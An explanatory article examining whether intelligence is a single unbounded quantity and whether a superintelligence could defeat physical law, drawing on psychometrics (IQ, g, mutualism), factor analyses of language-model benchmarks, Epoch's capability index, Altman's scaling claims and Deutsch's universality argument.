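# Is intelligence unlimited, and could a superintelligence overcome physical law?

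## What does it mean to call intelligence unlimited?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that would be far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Popular discussion of it tends to treat intelligence as a substance that a machine can acquire without end, until nothing is impossible for it. In some versions, this happens through the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which each machine designs a better one. In some fiction, the result is a mind so clever that the laws of nature no longer bind it.

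Masayoshi Son, chief executive of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, has put this picture plainly. Daniel (2024), in *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*, reports that in June 2024 Son described his purpose in life as creating a superintelligence 10,000 times smarter than a human. According to the Quartz article, such a system would help with disease, wars and even a meteor strike. Two years later, Asianet Newsable's *Masayoshi Son Believes Superintelligence May Arrive Sooner* (2026) quoted him predicting models "exponentially smarter than all of us". His written message to investors that same month, *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider* (Son, 2026), is more restrained and gives no multiple of human intelligence. In it, he promises that people will overcome the limits of human thought and performance, but makes no such promise about the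 limits set by nature.

### Intelligence and superintelligence

Whether "10,000 times smarter" could be true depends on what "smart" means, and researchers use "intelligence" in at least three senses. In the theory of machine intelligence, it usually means the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter built a formal measure on that idea after collecting about 70 definitions, according to an essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus. François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as efficiency at learning, or how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience. By that definition, a program that needs a million practice games to learn what a child learns in ten is less intelligent than the child, even if it becomes the stronger player. For some psychologists, intelligence is a test score.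 Edwin Boring gave the classic statement of this view in 1923, when he wrote that intelligence is what the tests test, though he admitted that this was a narrow definition.

A system can be very intelligent in one of these senses and much less so in another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set the terms of much of the later debate, thought we would learn very little from hearing that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, because the machine might be a bundle of special-purpose tricks for answering test questions and be good at nothing else. (The passage appears in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a 2015 article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.) Below, "intelligence" has the goal-achieving sense unless the text names another.

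"Superintelligence" has a loose definition and a strict one. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay, starts from Bostrom's loose definition, a system that outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), sets a much higher bar. Its superintelligence must reliably beat a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly an entire research field, who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. It must do so across virtually all tasks, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

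Both definitions compare a machine with people, without reference to a maximum, infinity, or power over nature. A system could far exceed the DeepMind standard and still be unable to do many things.

### Five claims in one picture

The popular picture runs together five claims:

1. Intelligence is one dimension, so that every mind sits above, below or level with every other.
2. Intelligence comes in amounts that add up, as lengths do.
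3. Intelligence has no maximum.
4. Enough intelligence solves any problem.
5. Enough intelligence defeats physical law.

Ranking things is different from measuring them. The order in which runners finish a race ranks them but does not show how far apart they were. Notes from the Circus relies on the psychologist Joel Michell's account, in which a true quantity needs both order and additive structure. Additive structure means that amounts are made up of other amounts, as two one-metre rods laid end to end make two metres. Son's figure of 10,000 makes sense only if intelligence has this structure, since "times" is an operation on amounts. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, assumes the same structure when he writes of "linearly increasing intelligence", because a linear increase requires steps of equal amounts.

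"No maximum" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a more intelligent machine is always possible, or that intelligence has no ceiling, and the first can be true without the second. In the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on, each number is larger than the last, but none reaches 1. Machines could likewise keep getting more intelligent, by amounts that shrink towards zero, while staying below a fixed ceiling. People who call intelligence unlimited generally mean that it has no ceiling, and an argument for endless improvement does not establish that.

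Even if intelligence has no maximum, there can be problems that no mind can solve. In noughts and crosses, for example, the game is a draw if neither player makes a mistake, and a competent child can learn to make none. No mind, however intelligent, could force a win against that child by its moves alone. It is also coherent to suppose that intelligence has a maximum and that a mind at that maximum, or well below it, could solve every problem that has a solution.

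The phrase "any problem" is also more useful if it covers only problems that have a solution within physical law. If sending a message faster than light counts as a problem, then a mind that can solve any problem can also overcome physical law, and the last two claims in the list become the same claim. Under the narrower definition, a person can expect that enough intelligence would cure every disease without expecting it to make faster-than-light messages possible.

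### Law and impossibility

Physical law, as philosophers of science often use the phrase, is a regularity that actually holds in nature, while known law is people's best current statement of it. The two can differ, as they did with gravity. Newton's law of gravitation was known law for two centuries, but it does not account for 43 seconds of arc per century of the drift in Mercury's orbit, which Einstein's general theory of relativity explained in 1915. Mercury's orbit had departed from Newton's slightly inaccurate statement of the law without breaking any physical law.

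A mind that defeats physical law is close to a contradiction. Whatever happens is part of nature, so no event can violate the regularities that nature follows. If a machine did something physicists had called impossible, it would show that their statement was mistaken. That could happen, and how much of known law a better physicist would need to revise is an open question. But a revision can also add limits, as when relativity replaced Newton's mechanics, which had no speed limit, with a theory in which nothing can be accelerated past the speed of light.

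"Impossible" also covers three different situations.

Some things are logically impossible because describing them involves a contradiction. Euclid showed that there is no largest prime number, since any finite list of primes leaves at least one out. No mind could find a largest prime, even if the laws of physics were different.

Other things are logically consistent but contrary to physical law. The standard example is sending a signal faster than light, assuming relativity is right about it. Judgements of this kind could be wrong if the known laws are wrong, so careful writers hedge them. For example, in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that certain physical laws "appear to be unbreakable".

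Practical impossibility is by far the most common kind. Something is practically impossible when logic and physics permit it but people lack the time, materials, money or data to do it. Amodei gives the example of particle physicists, who are very ingenious and have a wide range of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

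That exception is important because it shows where intelligence can make a difference. Amodei points out that a constraint which is hard in the short run may soften over a longer one, as when someone invents a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. Much of the appeal of the popular picture probably comes from cases like this. Powered flight was out of the question in 1800 and routine by 1950, but birds had shown all along that no physical law stood in the way. The history of engineering includes many practical impossibilities that people eventually overcame but no logical ones, so it doesn't show that "impossible" only ever means "not yet".

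### Who holds the picture

Critics have often attributed large parts of the picture of superintelligence to the people they criticise. *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium in 2017 by Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, lists five assumptions that he attributes to people who expect a superhuman AI soon. They are that AI is already getting smarter than humans at an exponential rate, that it will become a general-purpose intelligence like ours, that engineers can make human intelligence in silicon, that "intelligence can be expanded without limit", and that an exploding superintelligence can solve most human problems. Kelly holds that no evidence supports any of the five. He answers that intelligence has many dimensions, that neither human nor artificial minds are general-purpose, that cost will constrain the imitation of human thought in other materials, that the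 dimensions of intelligence are finite, and that intelligence is only one factor in progress.

Kelly argues by analogy that because temperature, space, time and speed are all finite, reason is presumably finite too. The analogy is weaker than it looks, since cosmologists do not know whether space is finite, and the existence of a limit would not show where it lies. Kelly asks why humans could not already be at the maximum. Chollet, in a passage reproduced in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), sees no reason in advance to treat human cognitive efficiency as an upper bound. Neither remark gives much evidence about where the limit is. Although Kelly wants to show that his opponents believe a myth, he does not list overcoming physical law among their beliefs.

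In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) charged Bostrom with assuming that intelligence is a "potentially infinite quantity" with a one-dimensional value, that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power, and that great intelligence amounts to "virtual omnipotence". Davis adds in a footnote that the quantity might be bounded by the finite size of the universe and other such cosmological facts. Rob Bensinger replied for MIRI, with page references, that Bostrom had said none of this. Bostrom does write down an equation in which an AI's capability becomes infinite after 18 months, but he adds that its assumptions would fail as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. He also calls the single dimension a simplification and says a profile of many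 abilities could replace it.

Bensinger's reply is convincing about what Bostrom asserts, but it does less to answer the other half of Davis's complaint. Davis had foreseen that Bostrom would call the single dimension of intelligence a simplification, and he objected that the expectation of a rapid rise from human to superhuman intelligence depends on it anyway. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* makes the same objection in more detail. According to the essay, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean the whole range of human cognitive skills when he argues that a superintelligence would be better than humans at building AI, but to mean a single quantity that can grow in proportion to its own size when he argues that the improvement would then feed on itself. Bensinger answers that the argument needs no overall quantity, because it can rely on programming ability and whatever specific reasoning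 abilities tend to rise with it.

Fewer writers claim that a superintelligence would be omnipotent than either of these exchanges might suggest. *ASI as the New God* (2024), a paper on the religious overtones of superintelligence, credits Bostrom with first attributing technological omnipotence to it, but also says that such a system cannot have unlimited power. According to the paper, people would come to see the machine as a kind of deity because it could do so many things. Amodei, who has a commercial interest in large claims for AI, thinks that very talented artificial researchers could speed up the key discoveries in biology tenfold or more. Yet he writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", and he rejects the view that superior intelligence would solve every scientific and engineering task almost at once, because building hardware and running experiments take time.

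Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind, who include both Legg and Hutter, show most clearly that one of these claims can be accepted while others are rejected. They place machine intelligence on a single continuum, based on Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure, which averages an agent's success over all computable tasks. But they give the continuum an endpoint, an ideal agent that no real machine can match. They also say explicitly that superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and they sort its limits into six categories: fundamental physics; real time; physical manipulation; ignorance, with limited observability and controllability; complexity theory; and logic. The limits set by logic are the strictest, and those set by fundamental physics hold as long as the known laws do. The other categories are more mixed. For instance, building things takes time and energy,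 and a more intelligent builder can reduce both but not to zero.

Few serious authors, then, accept the whole picture, and those who expect the most from AI are often explicit about which parts they reject. But a list of limits is a poor guide to what is possible within them. Genewein and colleagues concede that their list does not readily settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a complete human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate and biodiversity.

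## Is intelligence a single quantity?

Son's prediction that one mind will be 10,000 times smarter than another requires a scale of intelligence with a true zero and units of equal size. IQ, the best-known scale, has neither.

### How an IQ score is made

IQ stands for intelligence quotient, and the score was originally a quotient. A tester estimated a child's mental age from the problems the child could solve, divided it by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. The formula does not work for adults, because a typical forty-year-old does not have twice the ability of a typical twenty-year-old.

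Modern tests instead compare people with others of about the same age. The publisher gives the test to a large sample and fits the raw scores to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 15. This scaling is why about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2 percent score above 130.

An IQ score is thus a position in a group. Someone with an IQ of 140 is 2.67 standard deviations above the average, and someone with an IQ of 70 is 2 below it. The first score is twice the second only because psychologists chose an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If they had chosen 500 and 100, the same two people would score 767 and 300, and the ratio would be about 2.6. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the scale's zero is the freezing point of water.

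An IQ of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average. On the bell curve, about one person in 10^94,592 would score that high, so the number describes a rank in a population that could never exist. Even an IQ of 200 corresponds to one person in roughly 76 billion, which is about nine times the number of people alive. If a machine answered every question on an IQ test correctly, the tester would learn that it was above the top of the scale, but not by how much.

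### Order without amounts

A better choice of zero might not help, because intelligence may not be a quantity. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, argued that scientists who claim to measure an attribute have two tasks. They must show that it is a quantity, with the additive structure that lengths have, and find ways to estimate amounts of it. In his view, psychologists had worked hard on the second task and had adopted a definition of measurement that drew attention away from the first. The definition came from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who in 1946 called measurement "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules". Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, points out that this definition let psychologists claim to measure an attribute without investigating whether it was quantitative.

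The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which can scratch which, from talc at 1 to diamond at 10, and its numbers show only their order. Topaz (8), corundum (9) and diamond (10) are each one step apart, but laboratory instruments put diamond at several times the hardness of corundum, and the gap between corundum and topaz is much smaller. Adding or dividing Mohs numbers is therefore meaningless. IQ scores might also rank people soundly even though the intervals between scores mean very little.

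Alfred Binet, who built the first intelligence scale, seems to have thought that intelligence is not a quantity. Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, cites a remark in which Binet said that his scale did not measure intelligence but only classified people within a hierarchy of intellectual qualities. Michell calls a ranking whose steps differ in kind a "heterogeneous order". For example, learning to read words and learning to spot a flaw in an argument might both be steps up in intelligence, but there may be no common unit for comparing their sizes. If intelligence is an order of this kind, no test will ever measure it, however good tests become.

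Defenders of mental testing can reasonably reply that a quantity doesn't have to add up the way the lengths of rods do. Temperature is a quantity, yet combining two pans of lukewarm water doesn't produce boiling water. Data can also contradict some test models, such as the one devised by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. In Rasch's model, a person's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on the difference between the person's ability and the question's difficulty, and testers routinely check whether real answers fit. *Causal Rasch models*, a 2013 paper, compares a test of reading ability with a thermometer.

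These checks can't test whether ability is a quantity separately from the model's other assumptions, though, so a good fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Early thermometers did little more than rank things as hotter or colder. The theory of heat later gave temperature an absolute zero and a principled unit, but psychology has no comparable theory of intelligence. Michell's 1997 argument doesn't prove that intelligence isn't a quantity, but it shows that anyone who says "10,000 times smarter" is assuming something that nobody has established.

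### The general factor

There is strong evidence that people can be roughly ranked by general mental ability, though a ranking requires much less than a quantity does. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little obvious in common. He proposed that a single general factor, g, contributed to performance on all of them.

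To extract such a factor, researchers give many tests to many people and calculate the correlation between each pair of tests, where 1 means that scores rise in lockstep and 0 means that they are unrelated. They then find the weighted sum of the tests that captures the most variance, or spread, in everyone's scores. With ten unrelated tests, this sum would capture 10 percent of the variance. If every pair had a correlation of 0.4, it would capture 46 percent.

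The usual figure for real test batteries is 40 to 60 percent, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* by Krakauer (2026) of the Santa Fe Institute. Krakauer reviews the evidence that the pattern is not an accident of particular tests. Psychologists have found it in many populations and with many sets of tests. When they extracted g separately from batteries that different people had designed to measure different abilities, the resulting factors correlated with each other at more than 0.95. The g factor also predicts school achievement, job performance and health.

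This is a very good record by the standards of psychology, but roughly half of the variance remains unexplained. Psychologists also usually place broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge below g, with narrower skills below those. Test scores establish what Krakauer calls psychometric g, the statistical pattern, but not psychological g, a single capacity in the mind that causes it.

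### Abilities that help each other grow

In 2006 the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that the pattern could arise without any common cause. In their model, known as mutualism, each person has many separate abilities that grow during childhood and help each other to grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an explanation in arithmetic, for instance, and a better memory helps with both. They borrowed the equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another:

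$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,\frac{x_i x_j}{K_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the current level of ability $i$, $a_i$ is how fast it grows, $K_i$ is the level it would reach by itself, and $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps it. The first term describes growth that slows as the ability nears $K_i$. The second adds the help from all the other abilities.

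The simplest case has two abilities that help each other equally, by an amount $m$. Growth stops when $x_1 = K_1 + m x_2$ and $x_2 = K_2 + m x_1$. Suppose that the limits $K_1$ and $K_2$ vary equally from person to person but are uncorrelated, so that people start with no general factor. The adult abilities will still have a correlation of $2m/(1+m^2)$, so a psychologist who tested only the adults would find a general factor. If $m$ is 0.2, the correlation is 0.38, close to the 0.4 in the ten-test example above.

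Both accounts predict the same correlations in adults, so telling them apart requires other evidence. If g is a single capacity, something that raises it should improve every ability that depends on it, and practicing one skill should not improve the others unless it raises g. If mutualism is right, improving one ability early in life should gradually improve those connected to it, and the correlations should get stronger as children develop. Godfrey Thomson suggested another explanation in 1916, that every test draws on a large number of small mental processes and scores correlate because different tests draw on some of the same ones.

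If human g is a single capacity, an engineer could in principle build more of it in a machine. If it comes from the way human abilities develop together, a machine that developed differently might have no general factor, and the engineer would have no single quantity to increase.

### One factor in language models

Researchers have recently run the same kind of analysis on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with models in place of people and benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for AI) in place of mental tests. They nearly always find one dominant factor. Krakauer cites a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac and adds his own analysis. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) report similar results.

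| Analysis | AI models | Benchmarks | Variance that the first factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | those created since 2023 | about 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the methods and benchmarks differ. Most are higher than the human figure, probably in part because AI models differ from one another far more than people do. A model from 2019 does worse than one from 2025 at almost everything, and this alone makes every benchmark correlate with every other. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings on different benchmarks, and warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend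 to produce higher figures. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from his data, the first factor's share fell from 90 to 77 percent.

Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, argues that the dominant factor in such studies appears to stand in for model size. If so, the factor partly reflects something that developers choose in advance. The benchmarks may also be too alike. In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, a 2025 analysis that supported a single factor, a general knowledge test and a mathematics test shared extra variance because both contained mathematical questions. *ADELE technical blog* notes that Ilić and Gignac found one factor while another group found three, and attributes the conflict partly to tests that cover too narrow a range of abilities.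 Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), who analysed more than 4,000 models in *AI Cartography*, also describe substantial noise.

Krakauer thinks that the general factor is weakening as developers specialise. Among the newest models in his data, which include those trained to reason at length before answering, it explains only 64 percent of the variance on four benchmarks, down from 92 percent in the group from 2023 to early 2024. But the newest group contains just four models, which he says is too few to confirm a second factor statistically. He also reports that once he removes the general factor, the five benchmarks in his main analysis have an average correlation of −0.24 with each other. That figure is not evidence of specialisation, because when five benchmarks contribute almost equally to a factor, removing it forces what remains of each model's scores to add up to about zero, which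 by itself produces an average correlation of around −0.25. It is more informative that hard mathematics still goes together with graduate-level science, and simple arithmetic with writing code.

Epoch's analysis also found a weak second factor. Models that score high on it are good at using computers to carry out tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch calls it "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch uses it to distinguish between two explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated but rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch counts Claudiness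 as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

This question resembles the dispute about human g, except that in the contingent world abilities rise together because of the developer's budget, not because they help one another. The answer also affects forecasts, because in a contingent world AI could keep improving at everything developers pay for, but a breakthrough in one skill would not improve the others.

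### What the Epoch index measures

Epoch uses the general factor to give each AI model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Any one benchmark can distinguish between models only for a short time, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100 percent. By combining many benchmarks of different difficulty, Epoch can compare models that were never tested on the same ones.

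The formula, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, is close to Rasch's:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

$C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha$ is the benchmark's slope, which is how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. In Epoch's example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. A computer program finds the values of $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ that together best fit all the known results.

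Epoch AI acknowledges that the method assumes each model has a single capability number, which it compares to a chess player's Elo rating. The good fit gives this assumption some support. But a system with very uneven abilities can get a misleading score. Epoch notes that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

The units are partly a convention. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and says the absolute values are meaningless by themselves. Adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty would leave every prediction unchanged. So GPT-5 is not 15 percent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as a person with an IQ of 115 is not 15 percent more intelligent than average.

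Epoch does claim that the intervals mean something, and that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This depends on the formula as much as on the data. Suppose that we replace each capability $C$ with $S = 2^{C/10}$ and each difficulty $D$ with $T = 2^{D/10}$. The formula then becomes

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{S^k}{S^k + T^k}, \qquad k = \frac{10\,\alpha}{\ln 2}$$

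and it predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. On the new scale, GPT-5 is four times as capable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and steady progress on the old scale becomes exponential growth. If capability doubled every five points instead of every ten, the ratio would be sixteen. No benchmark result could show which of these scales is the right one. *Educational assessment without numbers*, a 2024 paper on school testing, gives a general warning about this: if a statistical model is a poor account of the thing itself, its results may reflect only the properties of the numbers in it.

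The five-point version has a real basis. Epoch says that when it launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Minutes are real units with a real zero, so it makes sense to say that one system has sixteen times the time horizon of another. That doesn't make it sixteen times as intelligent. If one person solves a problem in an hour and another takes sixteen hours, the first person is faster at that problem, but few people would call the first person sixteen times as intelligent.

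Epoch also says that the index has no maximum. This follows from the formula, in which the expected score approaches 100 percent as $C$ increases but never reaches it. It is not evidence that intelligence has no maximum, because the scale would have no upper limit even if every possible machine fell below 200.

### Altman's logarithm

In *Three Observations*, an essay from February 2025, Altman writes that the intelligence of an AI model "roughly equals the log of the resources used ...". He says these resources are mainly computing power and data. On this view, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. He also writes that it appears possible to spend arbitrary amounts of money and keep getting predictable gains.

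Taken literally, the claim implies that a model that cost a billion dollars has an intelligence of 9, because the base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to produce it. A model 10,000 times as intelligent would have an intelligence of 90,000 and cost 10^90,000 dollars, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. If we count in cents, the first model has an intelligence of 11 and the second costs 10^109,998 dollars. The answer depends on the unit because a logarithm of resources has no natural zero. Altman presumably means only that multiplying resources by a given factor always adds the same amount of intelligence. This avoids the problem but still requires a scale on which equal steps of intelligence can be identified.

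The evidence he cites does not supply one. Scaling laws, which Altman says are accurate over many orders of magnitude, describe how well a language model predicts the next word. As Kearns explains, the improvement follows a power law when developers increase the model's size, training data and computing power in the right proportions. Suppose, for illustration, that the avoidable part of the prediction error falls in proportion to resources raised to the power −0.05. Each tenfold increase in resources then removes about 11 percent of the avoidable error that is left. Starting from 1, this error falls by 0.11, then 0.10, then 0.09. These measurements are compatible with two definitions of intelligence. Altman is wrong if intelligence means low error, because the gains shrink, but right if it means the negative logarithm of the error, which rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase.

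A fairer test would use a scale built without reference to resources. The Epoch index qualifies, since Epoch makes no assumption about computing power when it fits the scores. If each tenfold increase in resources added about the same number of index points, that would be a real and useful regularity, but it would depend on Epoch's scale. On the version that doubles every ten points, the same results would show intelligence rising as a power of resources.

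Altman's third observation is that the social and economic value of "linearly increasing intelligence" grows faster than exponentially. He combines this with his claim that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources to explain why he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop. If value grew exponentially with the logarithm of resources, it would be a power of resources, and Altman claims that it grows faster than that. This may or may not be true, but economists could test it by comparing what AI costs with what it produces, without settling whether intelligence is a quantity.

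### Many abilities and no agreed weights

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think that AI systems can't even be put in a single ranking by intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues against the linear model, on which AI climbs from narrow skills through human-level intelligence to superintelligence. Like Legg and Hutter, they use "intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve goals. Across the many possible goals and environments, a system can do well with some and badly with others. To get one number, we have to divide the possibilities into types of task and decide how much each type counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there is no non-arbitrary way to do this. If one choice of task types and weights gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another, about as plausible, that gives a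 very different result.

For example, system A might score 90, 90 and 20 on three tasks, while system B scores 60, 60 and 70.

| Weights on the three tasks | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 66.7 | 63.3 |
| A quarter, a quarter and a half | 55 | 65 |

A leads if the tasks count equally, but B leads once the third task's weight passes 37.5 percent. The scores don't determine what that weight should be. An employer who needed all three tasks done might well prefer B, but that preference would come from the requirements of the job.

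Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a measure of intelligence that gives human tasks the most weight only measures resemblance to people. Humans cannot detect electric fields in water, talk to dolphins by echolocation or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and a test built around those tasks would place us near the bottom. Legg and Hutter's measure seems more neutral because it gives simpler environments more weight, but which environments count as simple depends on the reference machine chosen.

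IQ tests do not settle the weights either. According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, doing well on IQ puzzles at best correlates with other abilities in humans. A machine can solve the puzzles without having those other abilities. The two authors call AI a "strange intelligence" because it is superhuman at some tasks but fails at others in ways few people would. A silly mistake or a brilliant test result therefore doesn't prove whether a system has general intelligence.

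Chilson and Schwitzgebel also sharpen Davis's 2014 objection to Bostrom, arguing that a graph of exponentially growing intelligence needs intelligence on its vertical axis, which requires intelligence to be a single quantity. This is a good objection to the graph, but it doesn't rule out a rapid rise in what AI can do. A system that became ten times faster at writing software, and used that speed to improve its other skills, would change the world quickly even if no one could combine its abilities into one number.

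Chilson and Schwitzgebel overreach in two places. They rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner for the claim that different human skills correlate poorly, which is hard to reconcile with the positive correlations that testers have found for over a century. They also expect people to keep some advantages over AI for as long as the two have different architectures. This does not follow from the argument about weights, and the difference in architecture is weak support for it, since chess programs work very differently from grandmasters and still beat all of them.

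The argument about weights does not apply when one system is better than another at every task. Suppose that system C scores 95, 95 and 75. It beats both A and B on every task, so its weighted average is higher whatever the weights are, as long as none is negative. The scores do not have to be true quantities either, because the comparison uses only the order on each task, and stretching or squeezing a task's scale does not change that order. People who reject the linear model can therefore still say that one system is more intelligent than another if it is better at every task considered.

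How often one system beats another on every ability depends on how the abilities are correlated. If 20 abilities were unrelated, the chance that a given system would beat another on all 20 would be about one in a million. If the abilities rise and fall together, it happens much more often, particularly when the gap between the systems is large. The general factor is therefore useful even to someone who doubts that it is a single capacity, because it makes clear winners common.

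A system that met Bostrom's definition of superintelligence would rank above people under almost any weighting of tasks. The definition requires superiority in "virtually all" domains, which allows exceptions, but an exception would need a lot of weight to change the ranking. A system that scored 95 on 99 tasks and 0 on the last would stay ahead of a person who scored 50 on all of them unless the last task counted for more than 47 percent of the total. So the idea of superintelligence does not need a single scale, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligence would be catastrophic, deny in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* that intelligence is one. But being ahead on every task only ranks the system above a person. It gives no meaning to the claim that the system is twice as intelligent, or 10,000 times.

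## Is intelligence a condition that a mind either meets or does not?

Some thinkers hold that general intelligence is a threshold. On their view, a mind that has crossed it can in principle understand anything that any other mind can, so it makes no sense to rank minds by intelligence above that point. Those minds differ only in how fast they think and how much they can store. If this is right, intelligence cannot increase without end.

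### Universal computers

The idea comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape according to a fixed table of rules. Different tables give machines that do different tasks, such as adding numbers or sorting names. Turing showed that a single machine can do the work of all of them by reading another machine's table from its own tape and imitating that machine step by step. Computer scientists call such a machine universal.

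A universal machine needs very few basic operations. For example, a processor that cannot multiply can still work out 23 × 47 by adding up 47 copies of 23. This takes longer but gives the same answer, 1,081. Ordinary computers are universal if they have enough memory, so any of them can run any program that another can, though it may take longer.

For example, the science fiction writer Greg Egan said in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009) that his 1988 Amiga 500 could do anything his 2008 iMac could, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. His one exception was that the Amiga could not respond to outside events in real time. An Amiga floppy held 880 kilobytes, so two gigabytes of memory, a common amount in 2008, would fill about 2,400 disks.

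Universality can also arrive suddenly. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who founded the field of quantum computation, calls this a "jump to universality" in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. One of the book's examples, which appears in Eliason's notes, is how people write numbers. Ancient scribes could extend their numerals by inventing another symbol, but there was always a highest-valued symbol. Once the value of a digit depended on its position, ten symbols were enough to write every whole number. Another system might write those numbers more briefly, but it could not represent any additional whole numbers.

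### From machines to minds

Deutsch thinks that human minds have made a jump of this kind. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that because all thinking is computation, human brains can think anything that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) can. He says the only limits are speed and memory, and he expects technology to equalise both. In *The Deutsch Files II*, an interview with Naval (2024), he says that aliens could have faster computers with more memory than ours, "but that's it". He regards this as a claim about physics that could be wrong if quantum theory is wrong.

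Egan is more cautious. He suspects that "something broadly similar" to universality applies to minds and the things they can understand. He believes that if we met billion-year-old aliens, we could understand whatever they had to tell us, given enough patience "and a very large notebook".

The argument has five steps:

1. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
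2. Thinking, in any mind, is a form of computation.
3. A human being with a notebook is a universal computer.
4. So a human being can carry out any computation that goes on in any other mind, given enough time and memory.
5. **So a human being can understand or invent anything that any other mind can.**

Turing's result supports the opening premise if, as is widely assumed, no physical device can compute more than his machine can. Some philosophers deny that thinking is computation, but most people who expect superintelligent machines accept it. A person with pencil and paper can follow a table of rules, and Turing had human clerks in mind when he designed his machine. The argument is weakest in the step to the sentence in bold, because no theorem shows that being able to carry out a computation is enough to understand or invent anything.

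Deutsch knows that Turing's work is not enough to support his claim. In passages from the book quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, he calls people "universal explainers" and says he is only guessing that every AI would be one too. He admits that there might be intermediate levels of universality, but "tentatively" assumes there are none, because the relevant abilities all seem to have arrived together in humans.

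Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he also argues that all new knowledge comes from guessing explanations and then criticising the guesses, so every thinking being must create it in fundamentally the same way. He thinks believing in a realm that only superhumans could explain is no more reasonable than believing in Persephone and the other Greek gods.

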